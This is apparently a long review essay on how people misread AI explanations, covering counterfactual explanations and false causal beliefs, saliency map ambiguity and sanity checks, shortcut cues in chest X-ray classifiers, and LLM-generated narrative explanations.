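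Someone can read a one-sentence explanation of an AI prediction without having to explain anything, so they may never discover the gap in their understanding. The usual remedy is to have people try to explain the decision themselves. This makes them realise how little they know about how a doctor decides whether a skin blemish might be cancerous, but it is less effective at dispelling the illusion of understanding when an AI system makes the decision.

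People under this illusion overestimate how well they understand a model, but that isn't evidence that they hold a false causal belief about it. Tom could greatly overestimate his grasp of the salary model and still not intend to buy a plant. The illusion could make a false causal belief harder to correct if someone already had one.

### Tom asks for advice

Tešić and Hahn tested their argument on 93 people in the UK and Ireland, whom they recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Everyone read that their good friend Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked for their advice. The researchers assigned people at random to three groups:

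- The control group (30 people) considered factors related to salary and read nothing about AI.
- The prediction group (31 people) read that, while looking for ways to help Tom, they had found an AI system that used these factors to predict salaries. It predicted that Tom earned under £30,000, a cutoff close to the UK median at the time.
- The explanation group (32 people) read the same prediction and also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor. Every one stated that, had Tom had the feature in question, the system would have predicted £30,000 or more.

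The nine factors varied in how plausible they were as causes of higher pay. An advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors are plausible causes. An office plant and a smart watch seem irrelevant. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse flat look more like effects of high pay. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent ski trips.

For each factor, participants answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For *expectation*, they judged whether the factor was predictive, for example whether employees with an advanced degree would also have higher salaries. For *confidence*, they rated how sure they were of that answer. For *action*, they indicated whether they would recommend that Tom start a degree, or buy a plant, in the hope of increasing his salary.

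Asking about both expectation and action is the best feature of the design. A penthouse is a good sign that someone earns well, so someone who distinguishes prediction from causation should give it a high expectation rating and a low action rating. A counterfactual that convinced people only that a factor is predictive should raise the expectation rating, while one that gave them a false causal belief should also raise the action rating.

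The explanation group was more willing to recommend action than the prediction group or the control group (p < .001 for both), and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = .74). Learning about the AI system and its prediction changed people's expectations, but the counterfactuals produced no significant further change (p = .36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that counterfactuals affected causal beliefs in particular and that people weren't simply confusing a good predictor with a cause.

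The results for individual factors fit this interpretation fairly well. The groups' recommendations did not differ significantly for the degree and the job sector (p = .12), but they did for the other seven factors together (p < .001). People already recommend degrees to friends who want more money, so an explanation had little room to increase those ratings. Participants saw only a weak connection between salary and the plant, the watch and the haircuts, but those who read counterfactuals were still more willing to recommend them.

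For apparent effects of high pay, such as living in a penthouse, expectation ratings were high and willingness to recommend was generally low, as expected. The counterfactuals therefore didn't override people's common sense about these features. Tešić and Hahn suspect that the effect would be at least as large on unfamiliar subjects, where people have less common sense to rely on. This is plausible, since most patients know much less about blood markers than about office plants, but the experiment covered only salaries.

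### The replication

Tešić and Hahn call the effect size of 0.03 relatively small and describe the experiment as underpowered, with too few participants to detect such an effect reliably. They therefore recruited 271 people for a second experiment, which mainly tested a warning about correlation and causation. The 136 participants who saw no warning provide a replication of the first experiment. The table gives p-values for both experiments, corrected for the number of comparisons.

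| Groups compared | Action, first experiment | Action, replication | Expectation, first experiment | Expectation, replication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control and prediction | .74 | < .001 | .03 | .001 |
| Prediction and explanation | < .001 | .02 | .36 | .31 |
| Control and explanation | < .001 | < .001 | .002 | < .001 |

The main result held up. People who read counterfactuals were again the most willing to recommend action, but this time the prediction alone also raised recommendations. The article's text gives p = .02 for that increase, but the table above and the appendix to Tešić and Hahn's preprint both give p < .001. The appendix has .02 in the row for prediction and explanation, so the figure in the text was probably copied from the wrong cell.

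The prediction group saw only the list of factors and a prediction that Tom's salary was low, without any explanations. If that is enough to make people recommend plants and haircuts, they start reading the factors as causes before they see a counterfactual, and a developer could not prevent this by removing the explanations. If the appendix is right, the additional effect of the counterfactuals is also less certain than the effect of the factors and prediction alone.

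The effect of explanations on confidence did not replicate. In the first experiment, confidence was highest in the control group, lower in the prediction group and lowest in the explanation group. Tešić and Hahn speculated that people doubted the system because it relied on factors like office plants. They withdrew this suggestion after the second experiment, in which confidence was lowest in the groups that saw only the prediction.

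### Whether the recommendations reveal causal beliefs

The participants never said whether they thought a plant would raise Tom's pay. Tešić and Hahn inferred this from their recommendations, which is reasonable in principle, because a belief about causes is largely a belief about what would happen if you acted. But people can recommend things for other reasons. In some questions, participants were told to assume that Tom had the time and money, to keep them from weighing costs against benefits, but this also makes it easier to recommend something that is unlikely to work. Someone who thinks that a plant can't hurt, and that the AI might have noticed something, could give a slightly higher rating without believing that plants raise pay.

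The explanation group also had more information, because its members knew which way each factor moved the prediction and that changing this factor alone would take Tom past £30,000. The prediction group had read that they did *not* know how important each factor was to the system. The difference in recommendations might therefore come from this extra information, in which case a plain sentence stating the same facts ("the system predicts higher salaries for people with plants") would have had the same effect.

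Tešić and Hahn partly answer this. If people had taken the explanations as new evidence about which factors go with high salaries, their expectation ratings should have risen too, but the increase was not significant in either experiment. However, a non-significant difference between groups of about 30 people is poor evidence that there was no difference, and the 45 or so per group in the replication are only slightly better. Tešić and Hahn also do not report a test of whether the counterfactuals raised action ratings *more* than expectation ratings, which the argument requires.

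The questions also differ in scope, since the expectation question is about employees in general, while the action question and the counterfactual are about Tom. A participant who took the explanation as a fact about Tom's particular situation could express this only in the action rating.

Participants may also have followed a cue from the experimenters. They were looking for ways to help a friend, found a system that offered explanations, and read nine explanations in a row that all pointed in the same direction. Right after each explanation, they had to say whether they would recommend what it mentioned. In ordinary conversation, people assume that what they are told is relevant, so many participants may have concluded that they were supposed to use the information.

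But a wish to please the experimenters would probably have raised the expectation ratings too, and any such increase was too small to detect. The cue also resembles real life, where a customer who asks a bank how to get a loan and receives a counterfactual has good reason to treat it as advice.

Tešić and Hahn made up the AI system, its nine factors and the explanations, and participants had no information about the system's accuracy. Each explanation mentioned only one factor, while real tools often combine several changes in one counterfactual. They note that simpler explanations tend to influence beliefs more, so the ones in the study may have had a larger effect than a typical real explanation would.

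The statistics raise a further problem. The usual effect size for the test they used is

η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

where H is the test statistic (27 for the action ratings), k is the number of groups (3) and n is the number of observations. With 93 observations, one per person, the formula gives 0.28. With 837, one for each of the nine ratings from each person, it gives 0.03, the value they report. The analysis therefore seems to have treated nine answers from one person as if they came from nine people. This can make p-values too small, because a single participant who recommends everything counts nine times. The large differences between factors push the other way by adding noise to the comparison. The data are public, so anyone could check by repeating the test with one average per person.

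It also means that calling the effect "small" could mislead. Most of the variation in the ratings presumably comes from the difference between the ratings for degrees and those for penthouses, which no explanation could account for, so an effect size of 0.03 is a poor measure of how much the counterfactuals changed a typical participant's ratings.

### Mistakes about the model

People can also misread an explanation of a model before they draw any conclusions about the world outside it. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. In the first stage, each person answered the four questions about Alex's score using one explanation at a time and described how they reached their answers.

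They were generally good at reading what an explanation showed. When the explanation didn't contain the answer, many worked one out anyway. The table shows how many of the nine did so for each question.

| Question about Alex's score | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which inputs had the biggest impact on it? | answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of an input push it up or down? | answerable | 4 | 6 |
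| Would raising an input raise or lower it? | 4 | 1 | answerable |
| What could Alex change to reach a given score? | 3 | answerable | answerable |

Seven people assumed that the inputs in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important ones. But in the made-up salary model, the search changed the plant, although a degree raises the prediction more. Four people took the sign of a SHAP score as the direction in which to change the input. One of them reasoned about three inputs with negative scores that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a value that is too high can also have a negative score.

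Four people similarly inferred from the counterfactual that an input which had to increase must have lowered the score. This doesn't follow either, because Alex's income might already be above average and have raised the score, while a still higher income would raise it enough to reach the target.

The counts add up to 34 unsupported answers out of a possible 63, or just over half. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common these mistakes are in general, and asking a question suggests that it has an answer. Xuan and colleagues' later online study addressed the second problem by including the option "cannot tell from this explanation". For each type of explanation, 54 participants saw only the explanation and a brief note on what it communicates. They correctly chose this option for 28.7% of the unanswerable questions about SHAP scores and 16.4% of those about ICE curves. The study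 did not include counterfactuals.

Xuan and colleagues attribute these mistakes to leaky explanations, which hide details that people need to answer their question. People then fill the gap with their own assumption. The same SHAP chart can be leaky for someone who asks what Alex should change but not for someone who asks what drove the score. Leakiness differs from a cognitive bias, which may affect *which* assumption people make, and from an inaccurate mental model, which is the result.

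All these mistakes are about the model, so they don't show that explanations create false beliefs about causes in the world. If the bank bases its decision on the score, changing an input can change the decision, so it is sensible to look to a counterfactual for advice. In Tom's case, by contrast, a participant could understand the explanation of the model perfectly and still be wrong about the salary.

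The two kinds of mistake can also occur together. Someone who sleeps nine hours might take a negative score for sleep as a reason to sleep more. An ICE curve could correct that reading, but the person might then sleep less in the hope of a raise, replacing a false belief about the model with a false belief about the world. Information about the software can fix a flaw in Alex's explanation, but Tom needs to know why plants and salaries go together in the data, and the software doesn't contain that information.

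There is less evidence about how feature scores affect people's beliefs about the world beyond the model. People who see LIME scores change how much weight they give each piece of information in their own judgments. They also revise their beliefs about how relevant it is to the task, though unevenly, in a way that resembles confirmation bias. These revised beliefs aren't necessarily causal, because information can be relevant by predicting an outcome without causing it.

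### Counterfactual and causal wording

If the counterfactual form is what misleads people, it should matter whether an explanation uses "if" or "because". Warren and colleagues compared the two wordings in a 127-person experiment with a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had a full stomach.

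Participants first predicted the app's decision for 40 people and received feedback after each one. The counterfactual group read, for example, that 3 units of alcohol instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

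| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions more accurately than the control group (p = .003), but not significantly more accurately than the causal group (p = .245). Its advantage over the control group was fewer than 4 correct answers out of 80. People were still more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted them more. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* later found, similarly, that people judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but predicted the AI's decisions no better with them.

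Participants felt better about the counterfactual explanations than the causal ones, though the counterfactuals taught them little more. This looks like the illusion of explanatory depth, but the low ratings for "because" sentences need explaining as much as the high ratings for "if" sentences. The control group, which had no explanation, did not differ significantly from the counterfactual group in satisfaction or trust. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal sentences only repeated a fact about John that participants could already see, whereas the counterfactuals added a new value.

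Tešić and Hahn cite this experiment as evidence that counterfactuals lead people to interpret a system's inputs causally. The evidence is weak, because Warren and colleagues measured how well people predicted the app's decisions, not what they believed about causes. The experiment also could hardly have detected a false causal belief, because drinking less does lower a person's blood alcohol, and someone who read the explanation about John's drinks causally would have been right.

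Tešić and Hahn asked about action in the world but didn't compare different wordings of the same information, while Warren and colleagues compared wordings but asked about the app. A direct test of whether wording affects beliefs about the world would give one group the counterfactual about Tom's plant, tell another group in plain words that the system predicts higher salaries for plant owners, and ask both whether getting a plant would raise Tom's pay.

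The second experiment by Tešić and Hahn appears to be the only direct replication so far. The closest recent work is *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025), a thesis with 13 experiments and 2,756 participants. Two of the experiments compared counterfactuals ("if Tom had owned a plant") with *prefactuals* ("if Tom gets a plant"), which describe how things could turn out differently in the future. Dai found the two forms equally satisfying and equally effective at helping people understand a mock AI app, although prefactuals might be expected to sound even more like advice. Satisfaction and understanding are again measures of how people respond to the app.

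In five other experiments, Dai gave participants risky choices where the description of the options usually leads most people to choose the same one. When an AI system proposed the less popular option, a counterfactual explanation led them to switch to it. Such problems usually state the odds, which leaves little room for false causal beliefs. If counterfactuals can change decisions there, some of the extra plant recommendations in Tešić and Hahn's experiments may also reflect persuasion, without any new belief that plants raise salaries.

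## What people read into saliency maps

The sentence about Tom's office plant states which input changes and which way the prediction moves. A saliency map shows only where the model's score is sensitive, without specifying a change to the input or its effect on the prediction. Anyone who wants a reason for the prediction has to work out what matters about those places.

### One region, several reasons

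Suppose a network predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and its saliency map highlights a patch at the base of the left lung, beside the heart. At least three reasons for the prediction fit this map.

| What the network responds to | What would lower its score | Whom it would misjudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haze, where fluid has filled part of the lung | Clear lung in the same place | Patients whose haze has another cause, such as bleeding |
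| The outline of the heart, which is larger in many old and sick patients | A smaller heart | Young people with pneumonia |
| A monitoring wire, which staff attach to patients who are already very ill | No wire | Patients with pneumonia who have only just arrived |

A radiologist will probably assume that the network responded to the haze, because that is what they would look for there. The map could look the same if the network had responded to the wire. And since the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues does not show whether the score rises or falls, the network may even have predicted pneumonia despite something in the patch.

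Like the blood marker, the haze is an effect of the infection, so even a reader who correctly picks it from the three learns nothing about how the patient got pneumonia.

Highlighted text is ambiguous in the same way. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as a positive restaurant review, with "Mexican" highlighted. The highlight fits two interpretations. A reader who thinks the country matters would expect a different result for "Indian", while one who thinks the type of food matters would expect a different result for "fish".

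### How people rate highlighted words

The strength of a highlight should be easy to read, since the colour displays the score directly. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read it correctly. Fifty crowdworkers saw 150 sentences from online reviews, supposedly highlighted by an AI system, with deeper red for more important words. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it was to the model.

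Schuff and colleagues generated new random scores for each participant instead of taking them from a model, so the colours had no systematic connection with the words. If people gave longer words higher ratings at the same depth of colour, the difference had to come from the readers or the display. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings, with a separate curve for each numerical factor and an adjustment for people who rate everything high or low.

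They repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then ran a third study in English with scores from a real attribution method. The table shows which factors significantly affected the ratings.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth of colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
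| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's colour within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| How positive or negative the word is | yes | not tested | no |
| Frequency of the word in the language | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters, grammatical role, place in the sentence | no | yes | no |

In the first study, colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people did use the scores. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that ratings rose because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, perhaps because people who see many shades of red are reluctant to give the top rating.

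For causal stories, the most interesting effect is that participants rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to the model than their colour warranted. This suggests that they were partly answering an easier question, which is how much each word would matter to them. One participant could not see why a full stop should be important and gave it a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

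This result is less secure than the one about word length. It did not recur with real scores, although that study had only 3,000 ratings of ordinary highlighting. Real methods also tend to put their strongest colours on emotional words, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Random highlighting may also have made participants suspicious. If a system marked full stops as vital evidence that a customer was happy, it would be reasonable for participants to rely on their own judgement instead.

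Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the third study. The first replaced the colours with a bar for each word, with every bar the same width and on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. This almost completely removed the effect of word length. The second used the results of the first study to adjust the colours in advance, darkening words that people were likely to underrate and lightening those they were likely to overrate. People's ratings then no longer drifted during the experiment, but word length still distorted them just as much, but in a different way.

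Neither remedy helped with most of the other factors. Even with bars, which have a fixed scale, people still judged each word relative to the rest of its sentence. A follow-up paper, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), found that the highlighting of adjacent words also affects how important a word seems, and that the effect depends on whether the neighbour is on the left or the right.

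A bar chart is an easy improvement, and developers who highlight text should probably offer one. But it only helps people read the score. Someone who reads the bar for "Mexican" correctly still doesn't know whether the model responded to the country or the food.

### Highlights as an agent's reasons

When a person marks a passage in a letter and says "this is why I turned him down", we assume that the person read it, understood it and decided because of it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people make similar assumptions about a model's highlights. The paper calls this *social attribution* and distinguishes it from *causal attribution*, an account of the steps the model went through. An explanation can describe those steps correctly and still mislead people who assume that the model read and decided as a person would.

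Their main target is a design that its developers considered faithful by construction. One network, the selector, picks some words from a text, and another, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. The highlighted words are therefore exactly the predictor's input.

Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review to show what can go wrong. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was only disappointed that it was so short. If "Iran" mostly occurs in negative reviews in the training data, and the developers trained the selector to pick words that people would pick, the selector may classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass the predictor the word "disappointed", which reliably makes it output "negative". Readers will see an innocent misunderstanding of one word, even though the result would have been positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

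The positions of the highlighted words can also carry information. The selector might mark words near the beginning of a text for one class and near the end for another, and the predictor could learn this code without using the words themselves. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess a system's decision from the highlights' positions alone. It beat chance for every system they tested, by between a fraction of a percentage point and 19 points (69% against 50%, on film reviews). They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors use such a code. Positions could be informative for ordinary reasons, for example if reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last sentence.

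Jacovi and Goldberg propose running the predictor before the selector. The predictor classifies the whole text, the selector then picks some words, and the system checks that these words alone produce the same result. The highlight can't have caused the decision, because the decision came first, but it has a definite meaning, which is that these words would have been enough. This is a weak requirement. In a long, mixed review of a book holder, the single word "nice" might pass the check and still have had little to do with how the model weighed the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg recognize this problem and want the selector to choose evidence that explains why the model preferred one class over a particular alternative.

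The later work on folk concepts sets out what people expect from an account of behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Dirt covered the camera, so the software took a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign. The car went too fast, hit a bump that the software could not detect, and left the road. People naturally sort such an account into four parts:

- what influenced the actor's picture of the situation (the sign, the dirt)
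- the picture itself (a limit of 50)
- causes that bypassed it (the bump)
- what would have happened otherwise (with a clean camera, the car would have slowed down)

A highlighted region supplies only the first of these. It doesn't show how the network interpreted the region or, at least for text, what the network is comparing the input with. Jacovi and colleagues expect readers to fill in the missing parts by imagining what they would have thought in the model's place. A radiologist who assumes that the network saw haze is doing this.

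Both papers explain well how a correct highlight could lead people to a false story, but neither measures how often this happens. They rely on older psychology, such as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 experiment, in which people saw intentions in moving geometric shapes. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that the reader they analyze is fictional. The emotional words in the highlighting study provide some direct evidence, though the effect is modest.

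Jacovi and colleagues' standard for a successful explanation is more doubtful. They consider an explanation successful if it gives the reader a coherent understanding, meaning one that further observations of the model don't contradict. This is stricter than the coherence behind narrative bias, but it depends on which cases the reader happens to see. If every patient with pneumonia on a ward has both haze and a wire, observations from that ward will never contradict the radiologist's story about haze.

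### Maps that barely depend on the model

In the examples so far, readers have misinterpreted accurate maps. But a map can also look sensible even when it is nearly useless as a description of the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and computed a new map after each step. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps did, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed.

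In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network does no better than chance on new images, because it has learned nothing about what a 0 looks like. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

The likely explanation is that these maps mostly trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of a simple edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, and the pictures looked strikingly alike. In a photograph of a bird, the edges belong to the bird, so the map appears to show that the network has found it. Some methods were only partly sensitive to randomising the network's layers. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative signs no longer matched the original map at all after several layers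 were randomised, but the bird's shape remained visible, so a person judging by eye would still accept the map.

These results are eight years old, and researchers have since disputed what they show about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a map has few other places to highlight, whatever the network's weights. On composite pictures where only one of several objects determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. On that evidence, the randomisation tests give no reason to prefer either method. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, nevertheless repeats the original conclusion that methods like guided backpropagation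 can't help users understand a model.

The two findings are compatible. Guided backpropagation maps may contain some information about the network that composite pictures reveal. But people mostly look at ordinary pictures, and with those they could not tell a trained network's map from a random network's.

Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first one to a newer type of image classifier whose design yields a score for each patch of the image. The researchers found that the maps changed substantially when they randomised the weights, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses. That conclusion is too strong, because passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a meaningless pattern computed from the weights would also pass.

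### Chest tubes and metal markers

Failures in medical imaging show why it matters what a highlighted region contains. A *pneumothorax* is air in the space around a lung, which makes the lung collapse, and doctors often treat it by draining the air through a chest tube. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues split the positive cases of a pneumothorax classifier by whether the X-ray showed such a tube. The chance that the model scored a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without. The classifier therefore did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those doctors had already treated.

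The chest tube is another effect of the condition, and it sits in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung. A map that highlights this area will look right to a doctor whether the model relied on the tube or the lung.

John Zech and colleagues found a different cue in 2018. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital system in their data showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at another, so a network could predict the disease fairly well just by recognising the hospital. A network they trained to tell the hospitals apart did so almost perfectly. Its heat maps highlighted, among other things, the corner where technicians place a metal marker to label the patient's left or right side.

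The marker was easy to notice because nobody diagnoses pneumonia from the corner of an X-ray. Saliency maps are good at exposing misplaced cues like this, but not cues like the tube, which appear where a doctor would expect to look. Doctors are most likely to supply a medical reason when the cue is in such a plausible place.

Saliency maps may not reliably locate the right part of an image. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten common conditions in chest X-rays, and all seven did worse, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, clinics already use such maps for quality assurance, but Rajpurkar considers them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". However, the comparison doesn't show whether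 a miss comes from the saliency method or from the network. A map that highlights a tube instead of the disease scores badly against the radiologists, but it may accurately show what the network relied on.

### Treating the story as a hypothesis

Even so, one can defend these stories as hypotheses. A radiologist who sees the highlighted patch and thinks "haze" has an idea that can be checked, and people are good at coming up with such ideas. The story does harm only if the reader accepts it without checking. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting readers test their idea on the model by trying contrasting cases.

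*CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a five-step procedure for image classifiers. The paper starts from the ambiguity of saliency maps. A salient patch can stand for an object, its shape or its colour, and there is no simple way to tell which.

1. The software computes a saliency map for each image, averaging over several noisy copies to make it steadier.
2. Crowdworkers look at the salient patches and name what they see, including objects, parts, colours and shapes. In the trial, 58 people produced 565 annotations for 275 images.
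3. The researchers arrange these concepts in a causal graph that ends in the label the network outputs. One version uses a fixed template, in which an object affects the label directly and also through its colour and shape. The other uses an algorithm that infers the direction of each arrow from the data.
4. A linear regression estimates how much the presence of each concept changes the output. The graph determines what to control for: the object when estimating the effect of a colour, but not the colour when estimating the effect of an object, because the colour is a consequence of the object.
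5. The resulting equations answer what-if questions, such as whether the network would still predict "bedroom" if the bed were red.

To test the procedure, Biswas and colleagues trained networks on photographs of kitchen utensils in which each class had a typical background colour. This gave the networks a known false cue that they would probably use. The table compares these background colours with the colours among the five strongest concepts that CHIME found for one network.

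| Class | Planted background | Colours among the top five (estimated effect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tea spoon | yellow | green (0.46), yellow (0.43), bronze (0.22) |
| Fish slice | green | blue (0.47), gold (0.30) |
| Dinner cutlery | black | light bronze (0.74), black (0.32), brown (0.18) |

Biswas and colleagues conclude that CHIME can uncover planted cues. It found the bronze colour they had planted in the cutlery and two of the three planted backgrounds. For the fish slice, it missed the green background and ranked the blue one highly, although they had added blue to only a few images as noise.

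Other checks gave weaker results. If the ranking of concepts is right, the network should classify images with a class's strongest concepts correctly more often than images with its weakest. On average, this held in only 38% to 57% of cases, depending on the network and the type of graph, and an arbitrary ranking might do about as well. Biswas and colleagues also collected new images showing a class's strongest concepts and tested whether the network assigned them to that class. The class came first for 34% to 41% of the images and first or second for 68% to 74%. Guessing among the three classes would give 33% and 67%, a similar jump to the one Biswas and colleagues emphasise.

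They acknowledge that only one person annotated each image, that networks are far from linear, and that the concepts people name may not be the ones the network uses. The last limitation is serious for X-rays, because a crowdworker can't propose a slight difference in texture between two scanners as a concept.

CHIME also infers most of its effects from a regression on unaltered images, although a network can be tested more directly. Someone who suspects that the monitoring wire affects the score can check without a saliency map, by painting the wire out of the X-ray and running the network again. If the score drops, either the missing wire or the painting itself made a difference. Comparing real X-rays with and without a wire, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with chest tubes, rules out the painting and also requires no saliency map, but the two groups of patients will differ in other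 ways.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, go further and doubt that maps and similar tools are suitable for decisions about individual patients at all. They want hospitals to rely instead on thorough validation, both on their own data and on data from elsewhere. This makes sense for deciding whether to use a system. But average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a cue like the chest tube unless someone thinks to compare cases with and without it, so a map that prompts a doctor to ask about tubes would be useful.

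A hypothesis that passes such a test is still only about the network. If CHIME gave a monitoring wire a "causal strength" of 0.6, that would mean wires raise the network's predicted probability of pneumonia, not that they make patients ill.

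## The view that people need causal narratives

Some researchers argue that explanation tools should supply a causal story, because people already make up their own. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch and thinks "haze", for example, has begun to explain what the network did. These researchers argue that a list of scores leaves out what people most want from an explanation, a connected account of why the network made its prediction. They also think a story someone has checked is safer than one the reader invents.

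### The case for stories

The best-known argument comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), computer scientist Tim Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology. Miller found that people ask for explanations by contrast ("why did you refuse me and not my neighbour?"), pick one or two causes out of many, and treat explaining as part of a conversation. He also found that statistical generalisations don't satisfy people unless they also learn the cause. Someone who hears that people without degrees usually earn less, for example, will want to know why.

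A SHAP chart does badly by these standards. It scores every input, compares the case with an average rather than the alternative people asked about, and gives no reason for any score. But a counterfactual sentence provides contrast and brevity without telling a story. A better argument for causal narratives is that bare statistics leave people dissatisfied. SHAP scores are least able to meet this need for causal explanation, because they contain no information about causes in the world.

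Stories also stay in memory longer than statistics. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann found that a statistic's effect on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, compared with 32% for a story. The effect of a false story would presumably last just as long. The stories in the study were anecdotes about single cases, so the result doesn't show that people remember causal links in particular.

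Finally, people make up explanations when nobody provides them. In Xuan and colleagues' interviews, credit-card applicants answered just over half of the questions that the explanations they were given couldn't settle. If people will do this anyway, a careful narrator might at least start them with the right inputs.

Such a story can be about the model rather than the world. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) defines a narrative as a story-like explanation that includes cause-effect relationships between the inputs and the model's decision. A model's inputs do cause its output, so a narrative that kept to this definition could be entirely true.

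### Describing and explaining

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) distinguishes a description, which lists the inputs that mattered, from a narrative, which connects them. According to the paper, a description states what the model predicted, while a narrative explains why.

In the example, a model predicts that a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow €3,632 is a good credit risk. The description lists her SHAP scores in order of size: +0.13 for the amount, −0.12 for her age, and so on. In the narrative, the amount pushes the decision towards bad risk, her age pushes it back, and smaller factors help until the favourable factors outweigh the unfavourable ones.

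The narrative is easier to follow, and it shows whether each input raised or lowered the model's output. But it also describes the model as looking at the amount first and then her age. The narrator invented that order to give the text a beginning, a middle and an end. The scores contain no such order, because Shapley values average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Cedro and Martens want narratives to have four properties and propose seven automatic metrics for them. Several of these metrics use *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text.

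| Property | What the metrics reward |
| --- | --- |
| Continuous structure | Sentences that are harder to predict when shuffled, earlier sentences that make later ones predictable, linking words |
| Cause and effect | Words and phrases such as "because" and "as a result" |
| Fluency | Predictable text that doesn't repeat the same pairs of words |
| Varied vocabulary | Many different words, many verbs |

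Shuffling the sentences of the loan narrative raises its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, an increase of 52%, compared with 40% for the description. This is reasonable evidence that order matters more in the narrative. The causal metric is much weaker:

score = r / (number of causal markers ÷ number of words)²

Lower scores are better. The list of markers has 19 entries. The value of r is between 0 and 1, and it is smaller when a text becomes predictable faster as its sentences accumulate.

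To show that older metrics can score empty text highly, Cedro and Martens wrote a nonsense text that includes the sentence "Therefore, the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction." It has 7 causal markers in 64 words, a ratio of 0.109. Since r is below 1, its score on the new metric must be below 1/0.109², or about 84. The genuine loan narrative scores 223, and lower is better, so the nonsense also outscores it on the new metric.

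Cedro and Martens compared seven ways of generating text on six datasets. Their metrics separated fill-in-the-blank templates from freer writing fairly well, although no two methods differed significantly on the causal metric. They acknowledge relying on automatic measures instead of large-scale human judgements. The metrics can indicate whether a text reads like a story, but they don't distinguish true causal claims from false ones.

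### How software writes the story

Martens, Dams and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called XAIStories, which has a language model turn SHAP scores or a counterfactual into prose. For SHAP, the software sends GPT-4 a prompt with these parts:

- a description of the dataset and of what each input means
- a short account of how SHAP works
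- the model's prediction and the actual outcome
- a table with every input, its value and its score

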